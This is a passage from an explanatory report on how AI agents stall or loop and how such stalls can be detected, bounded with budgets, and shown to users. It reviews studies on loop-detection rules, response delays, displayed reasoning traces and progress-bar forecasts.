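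Other rules require several repeats in a row, and some ignore the results:

- OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, treats an agent as stuck after four identical actions in a row with identical results.
- Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, a report by a network of government AI institutes, count the same call with the same arguments on three or more consecutive turns as repetitive.
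- Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, describe a *harness*, the software that runs an agent's tools, that sends the model a reminder to change its approach after five identical calls in a row. It ends the run after eight identical calls in a row that all fail.

An invented run shows how much the choice of rule matters. An agent starts a software build at step 1. In steps 2–6 it runs the same status command five times and gets "queued", "2 of 8 parts built", "5 of 8", "8 of 8" and "failed". At step 7 it opens the error log, which names a missing file. In steps 8–10 it opens the log three more times and gets the same text.

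| Rule | Status checks, steps 2–6 | Log readings, steps 7–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: same call and result as any earlier step | No loop | Loop from step 8 |
| OpenHands: same call and result four times running | No alarm | Alarm at step 10 |
| Seah and colleagues: same call three times running | Repetitive from step 4 | Repetitive from step 9 |
| Fan and colleagues: same call five times running | Reminder at step 6 | No reminder yet |

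The status checks are *polling*, which means repeating a request because the answer may change. Each check returned something new, so they were not a loop, but they trigger the five-call rule and the useless log readings do not. The eight-call rule would never stop the log readings either, because opening the log succeeds every time.

An agent that repeats itself may still be making progress. Chen and colleagues found that about 30% of the repeated calls made by an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B returned new information. The joint testing report gives an example of repetition in which an agent sent the command "HEAD NORTH" three times. If the command moved a character through a game, as the wording suggests, the agent could have been taking three steps forward.

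Comparing results has weaknesses too. If the build had still been "queued" at the second status check, Chen and colleagues' rule would have flagged that check as a loop, even though waiting was right. Their detector also requires the two results to match exactly, so it would miss a loop whose log prints the current time.

### How often agents loop

Loops still occur in 2026 models. Chen and colleagues tested several on CodeGym, a set of coding problems that an agent solves through tool calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated at least one call with the same result in 21% of tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Flash in 40%. When the harness summarized earlier history to save space, the rates rose to 34% and 53%.

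A separate experiment suggests why summaries make loops more common. The researchers took 300 points from Qwen3-8B's runs and removed the record of the model's most recent call from some copies. The model repeated that call 3% of the time when the record was there and 49% of the time when it was missing. The harness began summarizing very early, at 1,400 tokens for Gemini and 4,096 for Qwen3-8B, so this should be less of a problem in products with room for more tokens.

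A loop is a bad sign, but agents often recover. With summaries on, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the tasks in which it looped and 12% of the others. Harder tasks may cause both loops and failures, so the difference in failure rates doesn't measure how much harm the loops did. More than half of the looping runs still succeeded, so many of the loops were brief and didn't stall the run.

Seah and colleagues compared two unnamed open models on cybersecurity puzzles. Model E made the same call three or more times in a row in 28.9% of its attempts, and Model F did so in 12.4%. The researchers also found *stagnant reasoning*, in which consecutive reasoning steps share more than 75% of their words, in 55.3% of Model E's attempts and 3.6% of Model F's. In one case, the model wrote that it was giving up because its tools did not respond, but the run continued and it wrote the same thing on the next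 turn.

Model F gave up explicitly in about 40% of its failed runs, while Model E did so in fewer than 10%. Giving up explicitly has one advantage for the user, who learns that the attempt is over.

Telling an agent that it is stuck may not help. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B's loop rate was 59% with reminders and 57% without them. Software that blocked repeated calls didn't stop the model from proposing them, so it saved no tokens. Ending the run as soon as a detector fired lowered the success rate from 25% to 22%, perhaps because some agents would have recovered.

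Training worked much better. The researchers collected cases in which an agent had looped and later broken out, and trained the model to prefer the action that broke the loop. Qwen3-8B's loop rate fell from 57% to 6% and its average run shortened from 15 steps to fewer than 5, while its success rate stayed about the same.

Another approach is to hand the task to a stronger model. Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, trained a small classifier to judge from an agent's recent reasoning and actions whether the agent was stuck. If so, a larger model took over. This is consistent with the experiment in which QwQ-32B escaped from its student's loop.

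### What the halting problem does and does not imply

There is a limit to what even the best detector can do. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly predict, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts. The program would run forever if the procedure predicted that it would stop, and stop if the procedure predicted that it would run forever. The prediction would be wrong either way, so no such procedure can exist.

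This *halting problem* differs from the problem of interpreting silence. An observer who sees no output from a process lacks information about it, but Turing's result holds even for an observer who can read the whole program.

The theorem rules out a test that works for every program, but some tests can still detect particular loops. For example, a program that uses no randomness or outside input will repeat forever if it returns to exactly the same state, memory included. Agents seldom meet these conditions because each repeated call makes their history longer, they usually choose each word partly at random, and the files and websites they read can change. A repeated call is therefore evidence of a stall but doesn't prove one.

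An agent limited to 300 steps will eventually stop, provided that each step also has a time limit, so the theorem does not imply that it might run forever. The user still needs to know whether the agent will produce something useful before it reaches the limit. They can find out by letting it run, but that is the wait they wanted to avoid, and no known method reliably predicts the outcome.

### Budgets and step limits

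Developers therefore set limits that apply whether or not anyone can tell that the agent is stuck. These can be limits on steps, running time, tokens or money. Fan and colleagues allowed 300 steps per task, and Seah and colleagues 2.5 million tokens per attempt in their standard setup.

A step limit restricts spending only loosely, because an agent usually sends its history back to the model at every step. If the history averages 50,000 tokens, the model would read 15 million tokens over 300 steps. Fan and colleagues give a price of $1.50 per million input tokens for Mistral-Medium-3.5, so this would cost $22.50 before any output. The average task on one of their coding tests cost about $3 with the same model.

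Some applications have no effective limit. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned 6,549 publicly available agent projects for cycles that could keep calling a model or tool. Their program reported 74 possible cases, and reviewers confirmed 68 of them manually, in 47 projects (0.7%). The true share may be higher because the reviewers checked only the cases that survived automatic filtering.

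Popular toolkits for building agents, such as LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK, provide limits on the number of iterations or turns, but developers sometimes leave them out or put them in the wrong place. For instance, a limit on an inner agent does not help if an outer loop keeps restarting that agent. In one confirmed case, a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA handled empty answers from the model by adding a request to "Respond with a real output" and calling the model again, with no limit on attempts. The conversation grew each time, so each attempt could cost more than the last.

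In 26 of the 68 cases, the cycle ended only if the model produced the right kind of output. This usually works, but it fails when the model is stuck. Hou and colleagues left out agents that run within proper limits in their code but make no progress, because reading the code cannot reveal this.

A limit can also be too tight. Fan and colleagues tested agents that had to stop when their history outgrew the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. With a window of 32,000 tokens, 79% of runs on a set of real software bugs stopped for this reason. When the harness shortened the history and let the agents continue, the share of bugs they fixed rose by an average of 36 percentage points.

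Past runs can show where to set a limit. Seah and colleagues recorded how many tokens each attempt used and whether it succeeded, then calculated how many successes would have fit within smaller limits. On the easier of their two puzzle sets, the gains slowed sharply after about 150,000 tokens. On the harder set, Model E reached the 2.5-million-token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. Doubling the limit barely improved its success rate, because it had been using tokens without getting closer to a solution.

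Restarting a stuck agent may be a better use of the money if repeating the task does no harm. For about half of the puzzles in the easier set, each model succeeded on some of its ten attempts and failed on others. An agent that is stuck on one attempt may therefore succeed on the next.

### What moving text tells the user

A rising token count shows that text is arriving, unlike in the Claude Code case with the faulty proxy. But it does not show progress, and neither does scrolling text or a growing list of tool calls, because a looping model can produce all three.

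After a while, continued activity can be a bad sign. In the joint testing exercise, failed attempts averaged 133 messages, compared with 28 for successful ones. Wei and colleagues found that two small models took 2.5 and 2.8 times as many steps in failed runs as in successful ones. A long run is a reason to check what the agent has been doing, but length alone doesn't justify stopping it, because hard tasks both take longer and fail more often.

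The most useful check is whether recent steps have produced anything new, such as a different error message or a changed file, but even this can mislead. Wei and colleagues describe *silent semantic drift*, in which an agent opens the wrong page or changes the wrong setting and then continues from there. Its actions don't repeat and each one looks reasonable, but they no longer serve the user's goal. A considerable share of the failed runs in their study ended with the agent reporting that the task was done.

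## What do people conclude from a wait or a thinking display?

While an AI system works, many users see little more than the time it has taken and a few words on the screen. Experiments with chatbots show that people use both to draw conclusions, mostly about how good the answer is or how much care went into it. Researchers know far less about whether people can tell a stalled system from a working one.

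### The old limits on waiting

Interface designers have long worked with three limits on response time. A response within about 0.1 seconds feels immediate, and one within about 1 second leaves the user's train of thought intact. After about 10 seconds, attention drifts to something else. The figures go back to 1968, when the psychologist Robert Miller estimated how quickly computers should respond in different situations. Nielsen later popularized them. Miller reasoned largely from human conversation and short-term memory rather than new experiments, so the limits are better read as rough ranges than as exact thresholds. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) treats them this way.

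Experiments show that small delays affect how people use and judge ordinary software. Tan and colleagues cite one in which an extra half second per action led people to explore less of a dataset. In another, web searchers preferred the page that loaded faster even when the content was identical. But the users in these studies gained nothing from the delay, whereas a reasoning model may take longer because it is doing more work. Some products let users choose a slower mode in the hope of a better answer.

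AI systems also routinely exceed the limits. Even the median GitHub Copilot turn took about a minute in the 2026 data, far longer than attention is supposed to last. Streaming makes the limits harder to apply, because the first word may arrive after two seconds and the rest of the text may take another minute. A chatbot's replies also take the form of a conversation, in which people are used to reading a pause as hesitation or thought.

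### Two, nine and twenty seconds

Tan and colleagues tested how people interpret such pauses with 240 US adults who used AI assistants at least monthly. Each participant completed three tasks with help from GPT-4o. Half had creative tasks, such as composing a slogan, and the others had advice tasks, such as improving an email to a friend who was thinking of quitting a job. Software between the model and the screen held back the first token until 2, 9 or 20 seconds had passed, then released the rest at 25 tokens per second. During the wait, participants saw only a pulsing cursor. Each participant had the same delay for all three tasks and rated the assistant once, at the end.

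Participants who waited 2 seconds rated the replies 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness on average, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. For usefulness, the only significant difference was between 2 seconds (6.19) and 9 seconds (6.44). These effects are small, with the delay explaining about 4% of the variation in thoughtfulness and 3% of the variation in usefulness (partial eta squared of 0.037 and 0.032). Trust, reported workload and the number of prompts participants sent did not differ significantly between the delays.

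The share of participants who noticed the delay rose from 27% at 2 seconds to 66% at 9 seconds and 82% at 20. Of the 140 who noticed it and commented, 45% said it made little or no difference. About 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and 14% suspected a technical problem. Both interpretations were more common after longer waits.

Participants who attributed the extra wait to deliberation or a fault were wrong, because the experimenters had added it. The software requested each reply immediately and held it until the assigned time was up. One participant wondered whether their internet connection had failed.

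The 31% figure needs some caution. The question that invited these comments listed thoughtfulness among the qualities the delay might have affected, and participants had just rated the assistant on thoughtfulness. This may have suggested the idea of deliberation to some participants. The question came after the ratings, so it could not have influenced them.

Tan and colleagues suggest that designers might deliberately delay some replies, partly because a pause can give users time to reflect. The support for this is weak, since only five of the 140 participants described using the time productively. They also warn that a product that pauses to seem thoughtful may be deceiving its users. Deliberate delays also make a crash harder to notice. If a product holds back every answer for nine seconds, users can't tell from the first nine seconds of silence whether the system is still running.

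### Explained waits and longer waits

*Explaining the Wait* (Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass, 2024) studied the effect of telling users why they are waiting. According to Tan and colleagues' summary, showing a line such as "Analyzing your request..." during a pause made a chatbot seem more transparent and increased users' trust in it.

Such a line can improve how people feel about a delay without helping them recognize a failure. If the connection fails while the line is on the screen, it may stay there, as the status words did in the Claude Code session that hung behind a faulty proxy.

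An experiment that did not involve AI suggests that explaining a wait does not remove all doubt about whether a system is still working. In *Counting the Wait*, Tan and Nov (2026) interrupted 425 people halfway through a set of visual puzzles for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Everyone saw a message saying that the system was processing their answers, and some also saw a timer that counted up or down. In 21 of 383 written comments (5.5%), participants said they were confused about whether the system was still working or had run into a problem. Such comments were most common for the longer waits without a timer, which also felt longer than waits with a countdown.

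Few people doubted the system, but a minute is a short wait by current standards. In *From Prompts to Worlds* (Pyae, 2026), 24 people used Marble, a commercial tool that turns a written description into a 3D environment. Marble typically took 8 to 16 minutes and gave little feedback during the wait. One participant could not tell whether it was still processing, had frozen or had hit an error. Another kept checking other browser tabs and hesitated over whether to refresh the page.

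Some of the confusion came after the work was done. Two participants missed the notification that their world was ready, and a third saw it but could not find the world. The study was small, so these cases show that such mistakes happen but not how often.

### A chatbot that displays its thinking

Many products fill the wait with text that appears to show what the model is thinking. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and about a situation that had upset them. For 77 of them, the chatbot replied with a suggestion and no "thinking" display. The others first saw an animated "thinking" pane for five seconds. In the emotional version, shown to 77 people, the text promised empathy and support. In the expert version, shown to 80, it promised reliable knowledge and professional guidance.

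GPT-4o wrote this text in response to a separate prompt asking for a statement of the chatbot's values and intentions, so it was not a reasoning trace. The prompt for the suggestion was the same in all three groups.

| Average rating | No thinking shown | Emotional thinking | Expert thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.01 | **4.71** | 4.22 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.19 | 5.29 | 5.58 |
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 35.2 | **49.1** | 39.2 |
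| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 61.7 | 65.4 | **71.6** |

*Bold figures differ significantly from the group that saw no thinking.*

Warmth ratings rose only with the emotional text. Competence ratings did not differ significantly, although people who saw the expert version often called the chatbot competent or logical in their comments.

The study did not ask participants to rate the chatbot's effort, but they repeatedly mentioned it in their comments. People in both thinking groups described the pause as time the chatbot had spent working on their problem. One said it was "really processing before responding", which gave them confidence. Some people who saw no thinking complained that the chatbot had made minimal effort.

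The display also disappointed some participants because it had led them to expect something more personal or sophisticated than the short suggestion that followed. Others found the promises of empathy fake or patronizing, and the wait irritated one participant.

The group that saw no thinking text also had no five-second pause, so comparisons with that group can't separate the effect of the text from that of the delay. The emotional and expert groups waited equally long, but the emotional version scored significantly higher for emotional responsiveness, by about ten points, so the wording itself had an effect.

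The pane ran on a timer, which matters for a user wondering whether a system has stalled. It stayed up for five seconds whatever the model was doing, and participants still took it as a sign of effort.

### What reading a trace does to the reader

Real reasoning traces are longer and harder to follow than two sentences about values. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), 100 people each rated one of four kinds of trace or explanation. They found raw traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 more mentally demanding and more frustrating than summaries of the same traces or explanations written afterward.

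In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning traces affect people's own reasoning. Their 559 participants worked with an AI assistant on ten logic problems like those in the LSAT, the American law school admission test. One group saw only the assistant's answer, another saw the answer with a summary of the reasoning, and a third saw the full trace first and had to press a button to reveal the answer. The researchers chose problems the models got right only about half the time, so participants could not do well just by copying.

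People who saw summarized traces scored about the same as those who saw only answers, but they trusted the assistant more and found it more appealing to use. People who saw full traces scored worse than those who saw only answers. All three groups substantially overestimated their scores, the full-trace group most of all. These results contradicted the researchers' predictions that either kind of trace would improve scores and that summaries would help people judge how well they had done.

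People overrate their own performance when AI helps them, even if they see no reasoning trace. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI help raised scores on similar problems by about three points, but participants overestimated their scores by about four points.

In the experiment with traces, the overestimation correlated with how appealing people found the interaction, but not with how much they trusted the assistant. Fernandes and colleagues connect this to *processing fluency*, the ease with which people take in information, which they can mistake for understanding.

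The result for full traces is harder to interpret than the one for summaries. GPT-5 provides only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, for the full traces. The lower scores could therefore come from the length of the text, that model's writing style, or the extra button. The other two groups both used GPT-5, so the finding that summaries raise trust without raising scores is more reliable.

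Readers respond to the content of a trace to some extent. In *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), an online study in which 68 people checked factual claims with AI help, correct explanations increased trust and confidence. Cues about how certain the model was did too, but a model can add these even when it is wrong. These findings don't show whether a trace accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

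All these participants judged text that had already led to an answer, whereas someone watching a live trace has to judge whether it will lead to one. If reading a trace makes people overrate their own answers, it may also make them too confident that they can see progress, but these studies did not test that.

### When slowness helps and when it hurts

The comments about effort in Cox and colleagues' study resemble an effect found in research on ordinary websites. *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) reports five experiments with simulated travel and dating sites. On the travel site, some participants could see which sources the service was searching while they waited. People sometimes preferred waiting for a site that showed its work over getting the same results instantly.

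Buell and Norton called this the *labor illusion*. They proposed that visible effort makes people feel that the service is working on their behalf, and that they value it more in return. The effect depended on the outcome, and people thought less of the dating site when it visibly worked hard but produced poor matches. The disappointed participants in Cox and colleagues' study, who had expected more after seeing the chatbot think, seem to have reacted similarly.

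In other experiments, people thought less of slower machines. For *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 people talk to nine AI characters in virtual reality, such as a hotel receptionist and a museum guide. The characters answered after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. When nothing filled the wait, participants found the slowest characters less competent and less engaging than the fastest. They also felt more discomfort with the slowest characters and were less willing to talk to them again.

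At the end, 31 of the 54 participants chose a character with the shortest delay as their favorite, and 33 chose one with the longest delay as their least favorite. A loading icon with a processing sound did not significantly improve any of the ratings. A thoughtful gesture with a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see..." made the characters seem quicker to respond but did not significantly improve ratings of their competence.

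Efendić, Van de Calseyde and Evans found a similar penalty in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (2020). Across seven studies, people judged slower predictions to be less accurate when they came from an algorithm, but more accurate when they came from a human.

The length of the wait alone cannot explain why the results differ, since a 6.5-second wait hurt the characters in virtual reality and a 9-second wait slightly helped a text chatbot. Several other differences between the studies might explain the results.

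- **How hard the task seems.** Efendić and colleagues found that people took slowness as a sign of effort in both humans and algorithms. But they thought prediction was easy for an algorithm, so extra effort did not suggest a better result. Advising a friend on a career change may seem hard enough to deserve some thought, while checking in a hotel guest does not.
- **What people are used to.** In spoken conversation, people usually reply in under a second, so a silence of several seconds feels wrong. Written exchanges allow longer gaps.
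- **Whether people can compare.** Maslych and colleagues' participants experienced all three delays and could notice that some characters were slower. Tan and colleagues' participants had only one delay each.
- **Whether the work is visible.** The travel site showed its searches, and a blank pause does not show anything.

No study here varied all of these factors together, so it is unclear which matters most. The studies also asked about different impressions, and a pause can improve one without significantly changing another. Tan and colleagues found higher ratings for thoughtfulness but no significant change in trust.

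The effects may also change with people's expectations. Tan and colleagues suggest that users who get used to fast models may become less likely to read a pause as deliberation. Their test used GPT-4o, which does not write out a reasoning trace before answering. Someone who uses a reasoning model every day may have learned that long pauses are normal, and may be slower to suspect a crash.

If visible effort and an apparently hard task both make people more patient, they could also keep someone waiting for a system that has stopped working. The risk would be greatest when a difficult request is combined with status messages that suggest the system is busy. These experiments didn't test that prediction, because they measured people's opinions of systems that were all going to answer.

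### Testing whether people can spot a stall

There may be no published experiment in which people judge whether a running AI system has stalled. *ReTrace* (2025) comes fairly close. Its participants read a reasoning trace and, among other tasks, identified steps that seemed unnecessary or redundant. But each trace was complete and the model's final answer was available on screen, so participants did not have to decide whether the model had stalled.

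Usage records alone cannot establish what people conclude from a wait. Anthropic's data on interruptions of Claude Code do not distinguish slow agents from hung ones, and they leave out users who kept waiting for an agent that had already stopped working.

A direct test could use recordings of real runs. Researchers would let each run continue to its end or its time limit, so that they knew when it had been working and when it had stalled. They would then show participants a clip from the recording and ask whether the system was stalled when the clip ended. Some stalls would be silent and others would be loops. Different groups would see the same runs through different displays, such as a bare spinner, a live reasoning trace or a list of steps.

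The working and stalled recordings should be equally long, or a participant could score well by calling every long run stalled. With equal lengths, a bare spinner contains no information that could separate the two kinds of run, so if people did better than chance with it, the recordings would have to contain some unintended clue. A separate round with natural durations could test how well people use elapsed time.

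Counting correct answers would not be enough to compare the displays. A participant who calls everything stalled will catch every stall. Psychologists deal with this problem using *signal detection theory*, which separates a person's ability to tell two situations apart from their readiness to give one answer. It starts with two rates. The *hit rate* is the share of stalled runs that the participant calls stalled. The *false alarm rate* is the share of working runs that the participant calls stalled. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

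d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. A d′ of 0 means that the participant cannot tell the two kinds of run apart, and higher values mean better detection.

In this invented example, four groups each judge 100 stalled runs and 100 working ones.

| What the group sees | Hits | False alarms | Correct answers | d′ |
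|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinner only | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0 |
| Live reasoning trace | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0.25 − (−0.25) = 0.51 |
| Live reasoning trace, with instructions that stopping a run costs nothing | 80 | 63 | 59% | 0.84 − 0.33 = 0.51 |
| Name of the current step and time since the last output | 80 | 20 | 80% | 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 |

*The last column uses unrounded values of z.*

Telling people that stopping is free raises their hits from 60 to 80 but doesn't change their sensitivity. It only makes them more willing to call a run stalled. The group that sees the current step also gets 80 hits, but with far fewer false alarms, so its display does help people tell stalled runs from active ones.

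The formula gives no finite result if a participant makes no false alarms, because z(0%) is negative infinity. A common fix adds 0.5 to the response count and 1 to the number of runs. Someone with no false alarms in 20 working runs would then get a rate of 0.5/21, or 2.4%.

Researchers should calculate d′ separately for silent stalls and loops. A live trace might make a silent stall easier to notice than a spinner would, because the text stops. It might also make a loop harder to notice, if people take moving text as a sign of progress. People would then detect more stalls but fewer loops, and a single average would hide the difference. Asking participants how confident they are would show whether the displays that make them most confident also help them most.

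The test should also include a round in which stalls are rare, as they are in a reliable product, because false alarms then outnumber hits. This happened with the loop detector. If only 20 of 1,000 runs stalled, even the best group, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, would be right about only one in 13 of the runs it judged "stalled".

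## Can the system say how far along it is?

In 1985 Brad Myers published a study of "percent-done progress indicators", an early form of today's progress bars. Most of the people who tried database searches with and without such a bar preferred having one. The bar divides the work done by the total work, so it needs a known total. A program copying 400 files can show 25% after the first 100. That count is right even if the program's estimate of the time left is wrong because one of the remaining files is huge.

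Any percentage shown while a model is reasoning is a forecast, because the total number of tokens isn't set in advance. The model generates tokens until it produces a special marker that ends the reasoning, and the chance that the marker comes next depends on everything it has written so far. A step at token 3,000 may solve the problem, or it may expose a mistake that takes another 5,000 tokens to repair. *Fuel Gauge* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the expected length of a reasoning trace and points out that nobody can calculate it without generating actual traces.

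### Progress as a forecast

Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, borrowed a definition from research on search algorithms. If a model has written *k* tokens of reasoning, then

progress = *k* / (*k* + expected number of tokens remaining).

Suppose a model has written 2,000 tokens and will probably need 2,000 more, so it is 50% done. After another 500 tokens, it finds an error and will now probably need 5,000 more. It is now 2,500/7,500, or 33%, done. An accurate progress bar would have to move backward, even though finding the error was useful work.

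The researchers first tested whether a model's hidden states already contain information about how far along it is. They generated one trace for each of about 25,000 math questions and divided each trace into ten equal parts. They trained a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier, to tell from the hidden state at a single token which tenth of the trace it came from. The best probe, on Qwen3-4B, was right 35.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and missed by about one tenth of the trace on average. On traces of more than 16,000 tokens, which were longer than any in its training data and keep users waiting longest, its accuracy fell to 21.2% and its average miss grew to two tenths.

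It is also unclear what the probe detects. A hidden state can reflect how many tokens the model has already written, and a probe could score well by combining that number with the usual length of a trace. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues caution that the result does not prove that the model tracks its progress through the problem.

### Models that report a percentage

In a second experiment, the researchers trained models to write a progress percentage after each segment of their reasoning. In one version, they randomly hid up to half of the earlier percentages so that a model could not simply learn to continue the series. Qwen3-4B trained this way had the best result on math problems, with a mean absolute error of 0.161, or about 16 percentage points.

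The table shows what an error of that size would mean five minutes into a ten-minute run.

| Bar at the true halfway point | Total time it implies | Time left it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 14.7 minutes | 9.7 minutes |
| 50% (correct) | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 66% | 7.6 minutes | 2.6 minutes |

*These times assume that the model generates text at a steady speed.*

Some readings would be further off, since 16 points is the average error. The error may also be above average at the halfway point, because the probes were most certain near the beginning and end of a trace.

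A progress bar frozen at 50% for the whole run would be wrong by 25 points on average. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, did worse, with an error of 28 points at best. Qwen3-4B clearly did better than the frozen bar, and better than dividing the current length by the average length for the same set of problems, which missed by about 24 points. But its new reports were only slightly more accurate than estimates based on its previous ones. Assuming that the total length implied by the previous report was still correct gave an error of 16.8 points, compared with 16.2 for the new report on the same traces.

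On logic and spatial puzzles outside mathematics, Qwen3-4B's error was 15.7 points, while using the median length for each type of puzzle gave an error of 6.1 points. The median method needs the lengths of finished traces, so it would not work for a new kind of task. But a provider with records of many similar requests could use something close to it without reading any hidden states.

The percentages seem to have little effect on accuracy. Qwen3-4B's average score on the math tests fell from 62.7% to 58.1% after training with percentages, but it fell to 57.6% after the same training without them.

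### How much of the error is unavoidable?

Even a perfect forecaster would sometimes be wrong, because the model chooses its words partly at random. A model paused after 2,000 tokens and run to the end twice from that point might take 1,000 more tokens the first time and 3,000 the second. At the pause, it would have been 67% done in the first case and 40% done in the second, even though the text so far was identical. A progress bar showing 53%, the average of the two, would be off by 13 points both times.

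Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues ran this test on 500 traces from each of three models. They cut each trace at six places and generated eight continuations from every cut, for a total of 24,000 continuations per model. On average, the true progress values from a single cut differed from their mean by 6.5 points for Qwen3-0.6B, 5.9 for DeepScaleR-1.5B and 2.7 for Qwen3-4B.

An estimator that uses only the text so far cannot remove this error. But for Qwen3-4B, this error accounts for only a small part of the 16 points, so better estimators should be possible. The comparison is rough because the continuation test used only one of the three math benchmarks and the original models rather than the ones trained to report percentages. The unavoidable error is probably larger for agents, because their remaining work also depends on what their tools return.

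### Reading the remaining length from activations

*Fuel Gauge* estimates the total length of a reasoning trace. A tiny network with 82,000 parameters reads the model's eight most recent hidden states and outputs a "fuel level", which should fall from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The software fits a straight line through all the readings so far and extends it to zero. For example, if the line has fallen to 0.8 after 1,000 tokens, it will reach zero at 5,000 tokens, which is the predicted length. The software repeats the calculation as the model writes, so a prediction is available during the reasoning but not before it starts.

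Yang and colleagues trained the network on only 200 traces and tested it on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. On difficult science questions, the network's error was 27% of the true length for Qwen3-8B and 32% for Qwen3-4B. Assuming an average length for every trace gave errors of 50% and 57%. On questions about videos, which the network had not seen in training, its error was 45–50%, while the simpler methods had errors of several times the true length.

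One purpose of *Fuel Gauge* is to reserve computer memory for a trace in advance. An error of 30% does little harm there, because the software can reserve more memory if the first block runs out. The same error matters more to a user who plans a break around the estimate, because the user cannot make a similar correction.

In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) used an even simpler method. They multiplied each number in the model's final hidden state by a learned weight and added up the results to get a position between 0 and 1. Smoothing the successive values produced a moving "loading bar". They tested two DeepSeek models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, on two sets of math problems. From each set they sampled 30 problems, generated five answers to each and kept only about six problems for testing.

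They also changed the hidden states to test whether the signal affected the model. Pushing them in the "further along" direction shortened the reasoning. In one example, the 32-billion-parameter model had to count the ways to seat eight people at a round table with three of them together. It normally kept going back over its work and had not finished after 2,048 tokens, but with the push it gave the correct answer, 720, after 806. The signal therefore seems to influence when the model stops as well as reflect how much it has written.

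*The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, by Rufail, Huang and colleagues, describes a similar signal, a pattern in the activations of several open models that completes exactly one turn over a chain of reasoning.

These progress predictors were tested on open models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, mostly on math or exam questions. The results may not carry over to the much larger models behind current products. Users of a closed model would depend on the provider for a progress bar, as they would for early warning of loops.

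### A full bar and a wrong answer

All these methods measure how close the model is to stopping, not how close it is to a correct answer. Qwen3-4B's percentages were about as accurate on the puzzles as on math, but it solved only 1.8% of the puzzles, so its progress bar would usually have advanced reasonably well even though the final answer was wrong.

Loops cause a different problem. Suppose a model starts repeating itself at token 2,000 and continues until the software cuts it off at 32,000. The formula would put it at 6% done when the loop began and 100% at the cutoff, so even a perfect length estimate would fill the bar just as the run failed. Without a cutoff, the trace has no end, so the formula has no meaningful value. Eisenstadt and colleagues trained their predictor only on traces that had ended successfully, so it had no examples of a model that never finishes.

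Some researchers define progress without relying on length alone. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) scores each step partly by how much it changes the probability of a correct answer. A step that raises the probability from 40% to 55% makes 15 points of progress, and a step that lowers it makes negative progress. The sum of these changes is closer to what a user wants to know, but calculating it requires a known correct answer, which a user's question usually lacks. *UPAIR* (2026) instead measures whether the model's hidden states are still changing, and treats progress as stagnant when they settle. That could reveal some loops, but the hidden states may also keep changing while the model follows a wrong path.

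A system could show a separate estimate of success alongside the progress bar. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained a probe to predict whether an 8-billion-parameter model would eventually answer a math problem correctly. After only four tokens of reasoning, the probe was right 76% of the time. It relied partly on recognizing easy problems, and was less accurate at telling successes from failures among problems of similar difficulty. David limited answers to 512 tokens, so some of the failures the probe predicted may have been runs that needed to go on longer.

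### When an agent's plan changes

A progress bar based on an agent's list of steps counts completed steps correctly but is a poor guide to the time left, because the list can grow and the steps may differ greatly in length. Suppose a coding agent plans five steps and has finished four, so the bar shows 80%. The fifth step is to run the tests, which reveal a fault that needs five more steps. The agent has now finished five of ten steps, and the bar drops to 50%.

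In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can keep revising such estimates. They recorded complete runs by five models on four kinds of task, including software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run, stopping at each turn to ask the same model either to give a range for the resources it still needed, such as tokens or money, or to declare the task impossible.

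For every combination of model and task, the estimates were too low more often than too high. GPT-5.2 Instant gave the best estimates on the software repairs, but in successful runs its range contained the true remaining amount only 44% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 completed more of the repairs, but its range contained the true amount in only 30% of successful runs. Later estimates were not reliably better than early ones. In the warehouse task, where the number of turns was fixed, projecting the average spending so far over the remaining turns was often as accurate as the model's own estimate of the remaining cost.

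The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, so a user relying on those ratings would usually have kept waiting. Even so, stopping a run as soon as the model rated the task impossible saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

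### Estimates in minutes

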